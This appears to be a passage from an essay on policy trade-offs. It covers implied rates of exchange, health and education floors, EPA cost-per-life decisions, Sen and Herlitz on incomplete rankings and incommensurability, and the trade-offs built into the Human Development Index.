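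For a convex set, the supporting hyperplane theorem guarantees that a straight line can touch the set at any chosen point on its edge and leave the whole set on one side. (With three goods the line becomes a plane, and with more than three a hyperplane.) The slope of the line gives the weights. At the point where h is 6 and e is 8, or (6, 8) for short, the line is

3h + 4e = 50

and every other achievable combination gives a lower total. For example, (8, 6) gives 48 and (10, 0) gives 30. A government that settled on (6, 8) for any reason at all therefore chose exactly what it would have chosen by maximising 3h + 4e. Only the ratio of the weights matters, and 3/4 means that the last unit of health cost 0.75 of a unit of education.

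If the achievable combinations do not form a convex set, a weighted sum can miss some efficient choices. Suppose a town can build a hospital, a school or a centre that does a little of both, and their scores for health and education are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Whatever the weights, either the hospital or the school has a higher weighted sum than the centre. Specialists call an efficient point "supported" if a weighted sum can pick it out. Neussel and Stein (2026) study how changing the scales of the objectives affects which points are supported in *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*.

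The objection still stands because a single number need not be a weighted sum. If the town scores each option by its lower figure, the centre gets 4 and the others get 0. *Scalarization via utility functions* (2024) proves that standard utility functions can pick out any efficient point if their parameters are suitably adjusted. But this also makes the objection less informative, because if some formula can be adjusted to fit any efficient choice, we learn little about the person who made the choice from finding one that fits. The objection is informative only if the same formula must also fit that person's next choice.

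### The price of a floor

A floor seems to do without weights. Suppose the government requires a health score of at least 6 and then raises education as far as it can. It also ends up at (6, 8). This floor is binding, since with a lower one the government would move resources from health to education. Economists call the education it could gain for each unit by which it lowered the floor the floor's shadow price. If R is the total available and f is the floor, the best education score is √(R − f²), and the shadow price is

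f / √(R − f²)

With R at 100 and f at 6, this is 6/8, or 0.75, the same rate that the weights gave. Someone who insists that the floor can't be traded for other goods has still accepted losing 0.75 of a unit of education for the last unit of health.

The two rules give different results as soon as the total changes. In this table, each pair lists health first and education second, and the rate is the amount of education given up for the last unit of health.

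| Total available | Choice with weights 3 and 4 | Rate | Choice with a floor of 6 on health | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | (4.2, 5.6) | 0.75 | (6, 3.6) | 1.66 |
| 100 | (6, 8) | 0.75 | (6, 8) | 0.75 |
| 225 | (9, 12) | 0.75 | (6, 13.7) | 0.44 |

When the total falls, the weights spread the loss over both goods, while the floor puts all of it on education. When the total rises, the floor gives the whole gain to education, even though gaining another unit of health would by then mean giving up less than half a unit of education. Which rule does better depends on what a health score of 6 means. If children start dying of preventable diseases below that level, a health score of 4.2 is a terrible result, but if 6 is an arbitrary round number, the floor wastes opportunities whether the total falls or rises. Below a total of 36, the government cannot reach the floor and needs another rule.

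The two rates of 0.75 also have different origins. The government that uses weights chose its rate directly. The government that uses a floor needed no view on the rate, which depends on how much education the country can produce after meeting the floor and changes whenever that amount does.

Even so, Fleurbaey is right that a numerical objective exists here. If the score is e whenever h is at least 6, and h − 6 otherwise, maximising it reproduces the floor rule at every total in the table. When the total is below 36, this puts everything into health. A floor can therefore be part of a single measure. But this measure has no steady rate of exchange, because no amount of education makes up for health below 6, and extra health above 6 adds nothing to the score.

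That matters under hard optimisation, which changes what is achievable, or at least what appears to be. Suppose officials learn to double the measured education score by drilling pupils, without teaching them anything more. With a total of 100, the government that maximises 3h + 4e now moves resources into education until real health is 3.5 and real education is 9.4. If officials can inflate the education score tenfold, real health falls to 0.7. In both cases, the government with the floor keeps health at 6 and education at 8.

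The floor is no help if health is the score that officials can fake. If they report double the real figure, the government with the floor needs real health of only 3 to meet it, so it ends up at (3, 9.5). The government with weights moves the other way, to (8.3, 5.5), because health now looks easier to produce. By the original weights, both results are worth about 47 instead of 50. Whoever sets a floor therefore needs to know which scores are hard to fake, and that matters more here than whether the floor has a shadow price.

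### A floor in American air pollution law

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to protect public health from toxic air pollutants without considering cost. Van Houtven and Cropper found that the agency's decisions were nevertheless consistent with a trade-off of about $15 million per cancer case avoided. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could consider cost only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level. In the decisions that followed, cost had no statistically detectable influence where the most exposed person faced a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000. Below that level, the agency continued to act as if avoiding a case were worth $15 million.

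In *When is a life too costly to save*, a Resources for the Future summary for general readers, Van Houtven and Cropper call the implied value above the limit "infinite". But the data behind the study give finite costs. The yearly cost of a control divided by the yearly cases it avoided is about $4 million per case for benzene storage vessels, $50 million for phosphorus plants and $179 million for benzene waste operations. The EPA brought the risk at all of these sources to 1 in 10,000 or lower. If the figures were valuations, they would imply that the agency valued people near benzene waste over 40 times as highly as people near benzene storage. A simpler explanation is that it was aiming at the same limit everywhere, and some places cost more to clean up.

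The agency also held to the limit less firmly than "infinite" implies. In 1989 it left the risk from uranium mill tailings piles at 3 in 10,000, although $16 million a year would have brought it below 1 in 10,000. That reduction would have cost over $360 million per case avoided, so cost may still have mattered when it was high enough.

### What the objection needs

To infer a rate of exchange from a choice, we have to assume that the choice was efficient. A government at (5, 7) in the example could have had more of both goods, so no positive weights would lead anyone to choose that point. It shows that the government managed its resources badly, but not how it values health. Real officials seldom know where the frontier is, so an outsider who infers their values from their budgets may mistake errors for values.

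The objection also requires choices to be consistent with one another, and there is a practical reason for this as well as a logical one. Suppose gaining one more unit of health means giving up 0.75 units of education in the north of a country and 1.5 in the south. If the government provides one unit less of health in the south and one more in the north, total health stays the same and education rises by 0.75 units. Defenders of separate measures have no good reason to accept this waste, and a common rate across regions would remove it. Morrall makes this complaint about regulation, and it is a good one wherever the units are alike. But a death from asbestos that a worker did not know about may differ from a death in a sport that someone chose, in which case spending different amounts to prevent them is not inconsistent.

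A single decision gives a rate of exchange at only one point, and the table shows that very different rules can share that rate. An observer would need to see the government choose again with more money, or at different costs, before concluding that it has stable weights. If the options are incomparable, a decision may imply no rate at all.

### What does not follow from it

Even a complete and consistent record of choices would not show that officials reasoned from the weights. Van Houtven and Cropper did not see the EPA's deliberations, and claim only that its decisions fit the hypothesis that it balanced costs and benefits. A government could keep its health score at 6 because a court ordered it to, or because the previous government did, and an economist could still calculate a rate of 0.75.

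It also does not follow that a government should fix the weights in advance and tell its officials to maximise the result. A rate worked out after a decision describes that decision, but if the government announces the same rate beforehand and attaches rewards to it, officials can exploit it, as the governor did when he was rewarded for his average score. The rate may also be out of date by then. If the conditions hold, the objection is right that a rate exists at the chosen point, but whether anyone should maximise a total weighted by that rate depends on how officials behave.

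Governments can use implied rates without turning them into targets. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010) describes "break-even" analyses, in which an agency works out when a rule's health benefits would equal its costs. For example, a rule that costs $60 million and saves ten lives breaks even if a life is worth $6 million. A minister who adopts the rule can be asked to defend that figure and explain why she rejected another rule that would have saved lives for $2 million each.

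This check works only if the agency estimates how many lives a rule would save. In January 2026, in a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, while still counting the cost to industry. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) reports that the agency had previously used about $11.7 million per life, and that in the view of the environmental economist Marshall Burke it was now putting "zero value on human life". In the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026), the agency says that not monetising a health effect doesn't mean it places no value on it.

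The agency is logically right, and anyone who defends a dashboard has to agree with it, but a dashboard would still report the deaths. Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), an opinion article critical of the policy, says the agency has also stopped estimating the number of lives saved and has extended the practice to other pollutants. In KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the legal scholar Richard Revesz expects benefits without a dollar figure to be easier to ignore when the costs still have one.

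Burke's figure of zero does not strictly follow from the missing price. KIOS describes the turbine rule as weakening pollution limits, but the law firm Taft, in *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*, describes it as tightening the limits on nitrogen oxides. If Taft is right, the agency accepted some cost for cleaner air, so it valued health at more than zero. But without an estimate of the deaths avoided, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the rule implies a thousand dollars per life or ten million.

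## Where implied rates of exchange are missing or do not bind

Someone who chooses between two goods reveals a rate of exchange only if she judged the option she took to be at least as good as the one she gave up. Sen thinks careful reasoning sometimes produces no such judgement, and that people can still choose sensibly without one. Several philosophers of value agree that some pairs of options have no clear ranking, though they disagree about why. Nussbaum argues separately that even the right choice can leave a wrong that its benefits do not cancel.

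### When reasonable weights disagree

Some comparisons need no weights, because one option is better on some count and worse on none. Sen calls this a "dominance" ranking. It requires everyone to agree that more of each good is better, so it does not work for anything that is sometimes good and sometimes bad, such as longer working hours. Sen expects most such cases to involve means rather than ends. He also expects dominance to leave many comparisons for people to settle by reasoning about relative importance.

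That reasoning doesn't have to produce a single set of weights. Suppose a town can afford a clinic, a school or a sports hall. Half the council counts each point of health double, and the other half counts each point of education double.

| Option | Health | Education | Total if health counts double | Total if education counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 9 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| School | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
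| Sports hall | 3 | 5 | 11 | 13 |

The school beats the sports hall on both goods. The clinic does less for education than the sports hall, but both halves of the council still prefer it, as would anyone whose weights lie between theirs. The two halves disagree only about whether the clinic or the school is better. Sen would rank two options whenever all reasonable weightings agree on their order, and leave other pairs unranked.

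How much this settles depends on which weightings count as reasonable. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that if every possible weighting must agree, only dominance can rank a pair, because one of those weightings puts all the weight on a single good. A narrower range of weights ranks more pairs. They tested this on the Human Development Index for 2004, when it was a plain average of scores for health, education and living standards. Among 177 countries, 69.7 per cent of pairs kept the same order whatever the weights, and about 92 per cent did when each weight could vary between a quarter and a half.

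The results were much weaker among similar countries. Only four of the 45 pairs of countries in the top ten kept their order under every weighting. Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and was ahead on all three scores, so no weights could reverse their order. Ireland also led Canada by 0.006, but Canada scored much higher on health, so giving health modestly more weight would have put Canada ahead of Ireland.

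Governments with targets mostly face small differences, because they compare this year with last year rather than countries as far apart as Norway and Niger. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* reports that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements on the index between 1980 and 2013 did not hold up under the set of alternative weights the paper chose. Partial orderings are therefore good for identifying severe deprivation but much less useful for judging whether a government has made progress.

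### Choosing without a best option

The town still has to build something. In *Reason and Justice* (2016), Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which has no better alternative. The clinic and the school are both maximal, and neither is optimal. The town can therefore reasonably build either the clinic or the school, but not the sports hall. Wells points out that economists often treat maximising and optimising as the same thing, which has led some readers to misunderstand Sen.

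Suppose the town builds the clinic, which gives it five more points of health and five fewer points of education than the school would have. This doesn't show that the town values a point of health at least as highly as a point of education. The council never agreed on that, and choosing the clinic shows only that it found the clinic permissible, not that it preferred it. It could build a school next year, at the same cost and with the same benefits, without anyone having changed their mind.

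In Sen's own, harsher example, a man called Ashraf can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Sen thinks Ashraf might reason as carefully as possible and still be unable to say that either outcome is at least as good as the other, though he could be sure that losing Nineveh is better than losing all of Syria. This may not be the best illustration, since many people will think the thousand lives obviously come first, but Sen needs only one pair of options that careful reasoning leaves unranked.

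Some rates of exchange are missing only because people have not finished working them out. Sen calls incompleteness "tentative" when more information or thought might remove it, and "assertive" when the reasoning is complete and there is still no ranking. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he observes that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Buridan's ass starved because it could not tell which of two haystacks was better, when it should have eaten either. A minister who has to sign a budget by a deadline is often in the same position, so her signature is poor evidence that she has settled on a rate of exchange.

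Sen also uses partial orderings to explain how people with different values can act together. Adam Smith would probably have wanted a larger role for markets than Mary Wollstonecraft did, but both wanted to abolish slavery, and neither needed a theory of the perfect society to oppose it. Partial orderings help most when a policy removes something that nearly everybody thinks is terrible, and less with choices such as how to divide a health budget between hip replacements and hearing aids.

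### Incommensurability, parity and vagueness

Sen warns against confusing unranked options with options that have no common unit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them without a common unit. Many philosophers, however, use "incommensurable" for unranked options. In *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* (2025), Herlitz calls two options incommensurable if nobody can determine that either is better or that they are equally good.

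The standard argument for such cases, which Ruth Chang and others have developed, relies on a small improvement. Suppose that neither Mozart's works nor Michelangelo's are better, and then somebody discovers a minor statue by Michelangelo that makes his output slightly better than we thought. If the two had been exactly equal, the statue would put Michelangelo ahead. If that seems absurd, the two were not equal to begin with. Joseph Raz called it the mark of incommensurability when neither of two options is better, but some third option is, or could be, better than only one of them.

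Herlitz applies the argument to health care. Suppose curing some number of headaches is neither better nor worse than saving a life. If the two were exactly equal, adding one dollar to the headache programme would make it the better choice, which is hard to believe. Someone can escape the argument by holding that no number of headaches could matter as much as a life, but that gives lives absolute priority. Herlitz thinks the same problem arises when choosing between more total health and a more equal distribution of it.

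Philosophers explain the gap in several ways. On one view, no relation of value holds between the options. Chang thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks "better" is vague, as "bald" is. If new statues by Michelangelo kept turning up, his works would eventually be clearly better than Mozart's, although no single statue would seem to make the difference. Vague words typically lack a clear boundary in this way. It may also be that one option is better and we do not know which.

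These explanations support the objector to different degrees. If the problem is ignorance, there is a correct rate of exchange that nobody has found. If Broome is right, there are many acceptable ways of making "better" precise, and each may have its own rate, so the rate is vague but not wholly absent. If Chang is right, officials can compare the options without there being any rate to discover. A budget office would have trouble telling these situations apart, because in each it may have a range of defensible weights and no good reason to prefer one.

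### What this means for comparing treatments

Health economists usually compare treatments in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by a score between 0 and 1 for the person's health. In Herlitz's example, technology P adds ten years of life and improves quality by 0.2 for eight years. Technology Q adds eight years of life and improves quality by 0.5 for eight years. Q⁻ is the same as Q but adds only seven years of life.

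| Technology | Quality gained | Years of life gained | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Q⁻ | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Q has the highest QALY total, P the next highest and Q⁻ the lowest. If officials keep the two benefits separate, they can rank Q above Q⁻ but cannot rank P against either, so P and Q fit Raz's pattern.

Some options can be ranked without an exact rate of exchange. Let k be the value of an added year of life relative to a unit of quality gained. P is better than Q if 10k + 1.6 > 8k + 4, that is, if k is above 1.2. Similarly, P is better than Q⁻ if k is above 0.8. If all reasonable values of k lie between 0.9 and 1.1, they all give the same ranking as QALYs. If reasonable values run from 0.9 to 1.5, P and Q are unranked, but both are better than Q⁻. So anyone who thinks the goods are too different to combine should still ask how wide the range of reasonable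 values is.

Herlitz also discusses a rule that would accept a medicine if it adds either one year of life or 1.5 units of quality for every $30,000 spent. This rule would work badly as a target because manufacturers would have a reason to concentrate on one benefit and neglect the other. For the same $30,000, a medicine that added 0.9 years and 1.4 units would fail, while one that added a single year and nothing else would pass.

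Neither way of handling incommensurability satisfies Herlitz. A list of separate benefits leaves more decisions to officials' discretion, which makes room for prejudice. A single number misrepresents the options by ranking pairs that have no ranking, and better surveys can't correct that. This misrepresentation seems less serious in a single decision, because if neither treatment is better, the formula can't select the worse one. It matters more over many decisions. If a formula always puts a group of depressed patients just behind a group of paralysed patients, the depressed patients lose every time, for a reason Herlitz would call merely technical.

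### When the right choice still leaves a wrong

Nussbaum's reply applies even when the options can be ranked. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), she separates the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Suppose a government can protect 10,000 homes from flooding only by building a barrier, and must clear a village of 200 people against their will to build it. A cost-benefit analysis might show that the barrier is worth far more than the village. Someone who asks the tragic question may agree and build it, but will also think that the government has wronged the villagers and owes them something.

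This usually changes what the government owes afterwards, not what it should choose. If the answer to the tragic question is that every option involves a serious wrong, it doesn't help the government pick one. It can affect the choice if one wrong is easier to repair than another. For example, the villagers can move to new houses, but nobody can compensate people who have drowned.

Simply counting these duties as costs, as an economist might propose, would not fully account for them. The analysis should certainly include the price of new houses, but a cost that the benefits outweigh gives no reason to do anything further once the decision is made, whereas a debt to the villagers lasts until somebody pays it. The usual cost-benefit test requires only that the people who gain *could* compensate those who lose and still be better off. Nussbaum's argument shows that the government may still have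 duties to meet when the total is favourable. It does not show that no number could represent the government's aims, since a more elaborate formula could carry unpaid debts forward from year to year.

Nussbaum asks the tragic question because it helps people design a society in which such choices are rarer. For example, poor parents may keep their daughter out of school because they need her wages to buy food. An outsider could calculate how much schooling they gave up for a day's pay, but the figure would mainly measure their poverty. A school that served lunch and held classes in the evening might remove much of the conflict. A government that took the parents' rate of exchange as a guide to their values could conclude that they care little about education, and so build fewer schools.

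In *The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard* (2000), the philosopher Henry Richardson objects that the standard takes people's aims as fixed before deliberation starts, although intelligent deliberation often revises them. Residents who begin by weighing a new road against a wetland may realise that they mainly want a quicker way to get to work, and that a railway would do. Unlike the tragic question, such a revision can directly change the choice, and it makes any rate inferred from the residents' earlier answers out of date. But deliberation has to stop at some point, and the residents may then still have to decide how much wetland to give up for a faster journey.

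None of this is an argument against weighing costs and benefits. In *The Tragedy of Costs and Benefits* (2020), Tallarita calls it indispensable for moral clarity in the fight against COVID-19, while warning people not to forget its limits. Officials can also use talk of tragedy as an excuse, since a ministry can look serious by expressing regret for every loss while repairing none. Keeping a record of wrongs restrains a ministry only if the people it has wronged can make claims on later budgets.

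### How permissible steps can add up to a loss

Partial orderings have a weakness that appears only over several choices. Suppose A+ is better than A, and B is unranked against both. An agent who has A+ may swap it for B and then swap B for A, because neither swap gives him something ranked below what he gives up. He ends up with A when he could have kept A+. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump, because a trader could charge him a small fee to get A+ back and then start again.

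The same thing can happen to a government. Suppose it scores 60 for both health and education, and reasonable weights for health run from 0.4 to 0.7, with education getting the rest. A reform cuts health to 50 and raises education to 67. With a weight of 0.4 on health, the total rises from 60 to 60.2. A later reform brings both scores to 56. With a weight of 0.7 on health, the total rises from 55.1 to 56. Each reform raises the total under a reasonable weight, but together they lower both health and education by four points. Ten such pairs of reforms would lower both scores to 20.

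No single weighting supports both reforms. The first is an improvement only if the weight on health is below about 0.41, and the second only if it is above about 0.65. The damage comes from changing the weights between steps, and it depends on how far they can change. If the weight on health may lie anywhere between l and u, and the first reform gives up a points of health, a round trip can lower both scores by almost

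a × (u − l)/(1 − l)

The first reform gives up a points of health, so it must raise education by slightly more than a × l/(1 − l) to count as an improvement at l, the lowest weight on health. The second reform can then lower education by almost as much as its health gain would justify at the highest weight. In the example, where the first reform gives up ten points of health, the two reforms together can lower each score by up to five points. If reasonable weights ran only from 0.5 to 0.6, the limit would be two points, and with a single agreed weight it would be zero.

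A minister who proceeds without a plan is unlikely to lose much this way, because she would have to find the right sequence by chance. Hard optimisation makes the problem worse, because a contractor who keeps whatever money the reforms release, or a machine that searches through thousands of plans, can look for a series of steps that nobody can call worse. Such an optimiser can exploit the gaps in the ranking without any false data, so a wide range of acceptable weights is itself a weakness.

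Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that an agent should never accept an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. He turned down A+ when he took B, so he must now refuse A. This stops the money pump without ranking B against anything. But a government following this rule has to keep track of everything it has turned down, including under earlier ministers and in other departments. The rule also makes the right decision depend on history. A government that turned down A+ is not allowed to move from B to A, but a neighbouring government that started with B is, although both face the same two options.

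The rule also fails in a version of the problem that Herlitz calls value leakage. An agent chooses first between x and y, and then between x+ and y, where x+ is slightly better than x and y is unranked against both. Choosing x and then y leaves him with a worse pair than choosing y and then x+. The rule allows this because the y he takes second is no worse than the y he turned down first. If the decisions come in the opposite order, the rule prevents the mistake, because an agent who has turned down x+ must then refuse x. In Herlitz's example, x+ is the same as x but $10 cheaper, so making the mistake a thousand times wastes $10,000. Two hospitals could make the mistake between them on the same day, without either knowing what the other had chosen.

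A stricter rule would treat every choice as a precedent. An agent who has chosen x over y would have to act from then on as if x were at least as good as y, so he could not choose y over x+. This prevents leakage, but it quickly uses up the agent's discretion. In the government's case, the first reform was an improvement only if health had a weight below about 0.41. Accepting it as a precedent would shrink the range of permissible weights from 0.4–0.7 to about 0.4–0.41, so a single decision would almost fix the rate of exchange that the government had declined to set.

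Herlitz considers picking one acceptable weighting and applying it everywhere. The choice among acceptable weightings is arbitrary, but if all officials use the same one, their successive decisions cannot form a cycle, and they have less room for favouritism. However, officials can exploit a fixed formula, as the governor did with his average score.

A government could instead keep the range of weights and accept a reform only if it improved on the present position under every reasonable weighting. Nobody could then lead it through a series of reforms to somewhere worse, because each step would be an improvement under all of those weightings. From scores of 60 and 60, it would refuse both the move to 50 and 67 and the move to 56 and 56. It could still accept a reform that cut health to 59 and raised education to 90, which is an improvement even with a weight of 0.7 on health. The rule is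 biased towards whatever the government is already doing, and it does nothing for goods that are missing from the list.

### Which choices need a rate of exchange

The objection is strongest for routine budget choices in which every good is already above its floor. A health service that approves hundreds of treatments a year makes many similar comparisons, and settling them at different rates is wasteful even if the goods are incommensurable. Its officials need a common rate, or at least a narrow range of rates. But they may have had to choose that rate rather than find it in their existing values, and they could have chosen another that was just as reasonable.

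No rate of exchange is needed when one option is better on every count, because any positive weights would give the same answer. Even someone who thinks lives and money are incommensurable can easily choose a vaccination programme that saves both and harms nothing else people value. A rate is also unnecessary when a dashboard is used only for monitoring, since a statistical office can report two changes without weighing one against the other. The need for a rate arises when someone uses the report to make a trade-off, such as a minister who moves money from schools to clinics.

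Floors let the government postpone the question as long as it can meet all of them. In the earlier example, the squares of the country's health and education scores can add up to at most 100. If the government sets a floor of 8 for each score, meeting both would take a total of 128, so it has to miss at least one of them.

| Rule | Health | Education | Floors reached | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
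| Health floor first | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Education floor first | 6 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest total shortfall | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 1.9 |

A government that wants to reach as many floors as possible will let one good fall short so that the other reaches its floor, while one that wants the smallest total shortfall will divide its resources evenly and reach neither floor. The floors do not determine which aim is right. Someone has to judge how bad a shortfall in health is compared with one in education, which is the kind of comparison the floors had allowed the government to avoid. This judgement is narrower than a full welfare function because it requires no view about trade-offs above the floors, but it concerns the losses that matter most.

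Officials under pressure may find it easier to lower both floors to 7, which the country has the resources to meet, and announce that they have met every target, even if nobody's health or education has improved. Nussbaum's tragic question has a practical use here, because a government that admits it has left people below a justified floor has a reason to find more resources, which it loses if it redefines the floor. The officials who have to meet a floor should therefore not have the power to change it.

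## How the Human Development Index, the poverty index and the UN dashboard handle trade-offs

Statisticians, not governments, usually write the formulas that international bodies use to compare countries, and their choice of formula settles many trade-offs before any minister faces them. The United Nations has three contrasting designs. The Human Development Index (HDI) multiplies three components together, the global poverty index adds up each household's deprivations, and the dashboard that an expert group proposed in May 2026 leaves 31 indicators uncombined. One way to compare these designs is to work out what a government would do if it wanted only to raise its score.

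### How the Human Development Index trades income against health

The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq created the Human Development Index in 1990 with a group of scholars including Sen. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, quote his objection to any measure that "values a gun several hundred times more than a bottle of milk". He was objecting to the relative values such a measure gives to different goods, so it is fair to ask what relative values his own index contains.

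Statisticians first put each component on a scale from 0 to 1, using a fixed minimum and maximum. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years and income per head from $100 to $75,000. Education is the average of two scores, one for the years of school that a child starting now can expect (0 to 18) and one for the years that adults have completed (0 to 15). Income enters as a logarithm, because an extra dollar does less for people's capabilities the richer they are. The formula is then

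HDI = (Health × Education × Income)^(1/3)

Benin, for example, has a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806 per person. Its scores are 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gives an HDI of 0.515.

Until 2010 the index was the plain average of the three scores. Klugman and Kovacevic, who both worked at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, explain that it changed because, under a plain average, a point of health counts the same however unhealthy the country is, and a high income score can fully make up for a low health score. The geometric mean that replaced it gives more weight to the weakest score. They describe it as a compromise between the plain average and scoring a country by its worst score alone.

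The trade-off between income and health is the extra income that would keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. For small changes, and with today's minimum and maximum values, it is

y × ln(75,000/100)/65 under the plain average, and

y × ln(y/100)/(L − 20) under the geometric mean,

where y is income per head and L is life expectancy. The table applies both formulas to Benin, to Nepal and to two invented countries.

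| Country | Income per head | Life expectancy | Value of a year, plain average | Value of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor (invented) | $150 | 50 | $15 | $2 |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $388 | $340 |
| Nepal | $4,726 | 70.4 | $481 | $362 |
| Rich (invented) | $60,000 | 82 | $6,111 | $6,191 |

Under the plain average, a year of life is worth about 10 per cent of income everywhere. Under the geometric mean, the percentage rises with income and falls with life expectancy. It is 9 per cent in Benin and below 8 per cent in Nepal, which is a little richer but much healthier. In the invented poor country it is just over 1 per cent.

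Rodriguez (2010), in *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa*, defended the new formula on behalf of UNDP with the example of an HIV epidemic. He argued that a country should give health more priority after an epidemic than before, which a plain average would not reflect. The geometric mean does. If Benin's life expectancy fell by ten years, the value of an extra year of life would rise from $340 to about $450 under the geometric mean, but stay at $388 under the plain average. However, the same property works against health in the very poorest countries, because their weakest component is usually income and so the formula favours income.

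### A year of life for 51 cents

Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, calculated these trade-offs for the first version of the index to use the geometric mean in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011). The index implicitly valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 of yearly income per person in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, which was less than 0.3 per cent of average income there. The value was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The richest country had 460 times the income of the poorest, but its implied value for a year of life was over 17,000 times as high. Zimbabwe could have raised its index with a policy that cut life expectancy by a year and increased yearly income by $0.52 per person. The change of formula lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

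Rodriguez replied that these figures are not values. He argued that the HDI is an index of capabilities, not a utility function or a social welfare function, and that societies may also care about other things. On his reading, the gap between Zimbabwe and the rich countries reflects how much income adds to capabilities compared with health. Extra income adds almost nothing in a rich country, so its contribution in a poor one looks enormous by comparison.

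Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this inconsistent. Rodriguez had praised the new formula for making the components imperfect substitutes, but how well one component substitutes for another is a trade-off. If trade-offs were irrelevant, there would have been no reason to change the formula.

Ravallion seems right about this. A government that only wanted a higher score would accept the 52 cents whatever the index is called. The word "capabilities" doesn't make the Zimbabwean figure easier to defend either, because an extra 0.3 per cent of a tiny income buys hardly any food or shelter, while a year of life greatly expands what a person can do.

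The extreme figures depend heavily on the minimum income the designers chose, though. In 2010 it was $163, and Zimbabwe's income was only just above it. In a country with an income of $170 and a life expectancy of 50, a year of life is worth 24 cents if the minimum is $163 and $3 if it is $100. Ravallion grants that Zimbabwe's income was unusually low, and notes that other bounds would have made the valuations less sensitive to the new formula. For a country like Benin, the geometric mean now lowers the value of a year of life by only about an eighth.

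Ravallion proposed an alternative developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. It also makes the components imperfect substitutes, but it treats income like the other two instead of taking its logarithm. Rodriguez objected that Ravallion gave no ethical reason for treating income this way. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* later found support for both sides, since Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs and the HDI produces more sensible rankings. Choosing a formula because its ranking of countries looks right is therefore risky, since the trade-offs behind the ranking can still be strange and a government that maximises the index responds to those trade-offs.

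### What raises the index fastest

A government in Benin that cared only about its HDI would probably start with school enrolment. One more year of expected schooling would raise the index by about 0.012, as much as 2.9 more years of life expectancy or 29 per cent more income. The world average rose by only 0.001 in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low; 2030 target slips to 2060* (2026). Ravallion's objection therefore also applies in the other direction. The abstract of *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) describes the new valuations of schooling as many times its economic returns.

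Expected schooling can also change quickly, because it depends on who is enrolled now. Klugman and Kovacevic contrast measures of this kind with the schooling adults have already completed, which responds slowly to policy. The education score is a plain average of the two, so a government can fully offset low adult schooling in the score by enrolling more children. UNDP defends this by arguing that many developing countries have few educated adults but are eager to get every child into school.

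The schooling measures in the Human Development Index can rise even if pupils learn nothing. UNDP considered adjusting for test results, but comparable scores existed for fewer than 50 countries. Expected years of schooling also doesn't account for repeated years, as Klugman and Kovacevic acknowledge, so a country that makes pupils repeat years can look better than one that moves them on. A minister under pressure could raise the index by enrolling more children and making pupils repeat years.

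The geometric mean does have an advantage when governments optimise it, which its designers don't mention. They liked it partly because multiplying one component by a constant leaves the ranking of countries unchanged. In the earlier example, the squares of a country's health and education scores can add up to at most 100, and a government that maximises either the plain average or the geometric mean will choose 7.1 for each. If officials learn to double the measured education score by drilling pupils, a government maximising the plain average will shift resources until real health is 4.5 and real education is 8.9. A government maximising the geometric mean will keep both at 7.1, because doubling the measured education score multiplies the index by the same factor for every combination of health and education.

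The fake gain still raises the published figure by 41 per cent, but it doesn't draw money away from health. This protection holds only when faking multiplies a score. If officials could instead add five points to the education score regardless of how the schools were doing, real education would fall to 5.9, because the government would not need to work as hard for a good score.

All the components are national figures, so our imaginary government would also be indifferent to who gets the extra income. UNDP publishes a separate index that corrects for inequality by multiplying each component by one minus a measure of how unequally people share it. This correction lowers Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437. But UNDP acknowledges that the index cannot show whether the same people do badly on health, schooling and income, because the data on the three come from different sources.

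UNDP deals with the environment in a similar way, through an index adjusted for carbon emissions and the use of materials. The adjustment lowers the world's score by 10.1 per cent, according to Hsu, Tapia and colleagues (2026) in *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The 2026 report added a Nature Relationship Index and a Planetary Hazards Index, according to NDTV Profit's *Human Development Stalls At Historic Low As Poorest Nations Fall Further Behind* (2026). So UNDP has responded to complaints about what the HDI leaves out mainly by publishing more composite indices beside it, which together are close to a dashboard. A country can still clear its forests without lowering its score on the original HDI.

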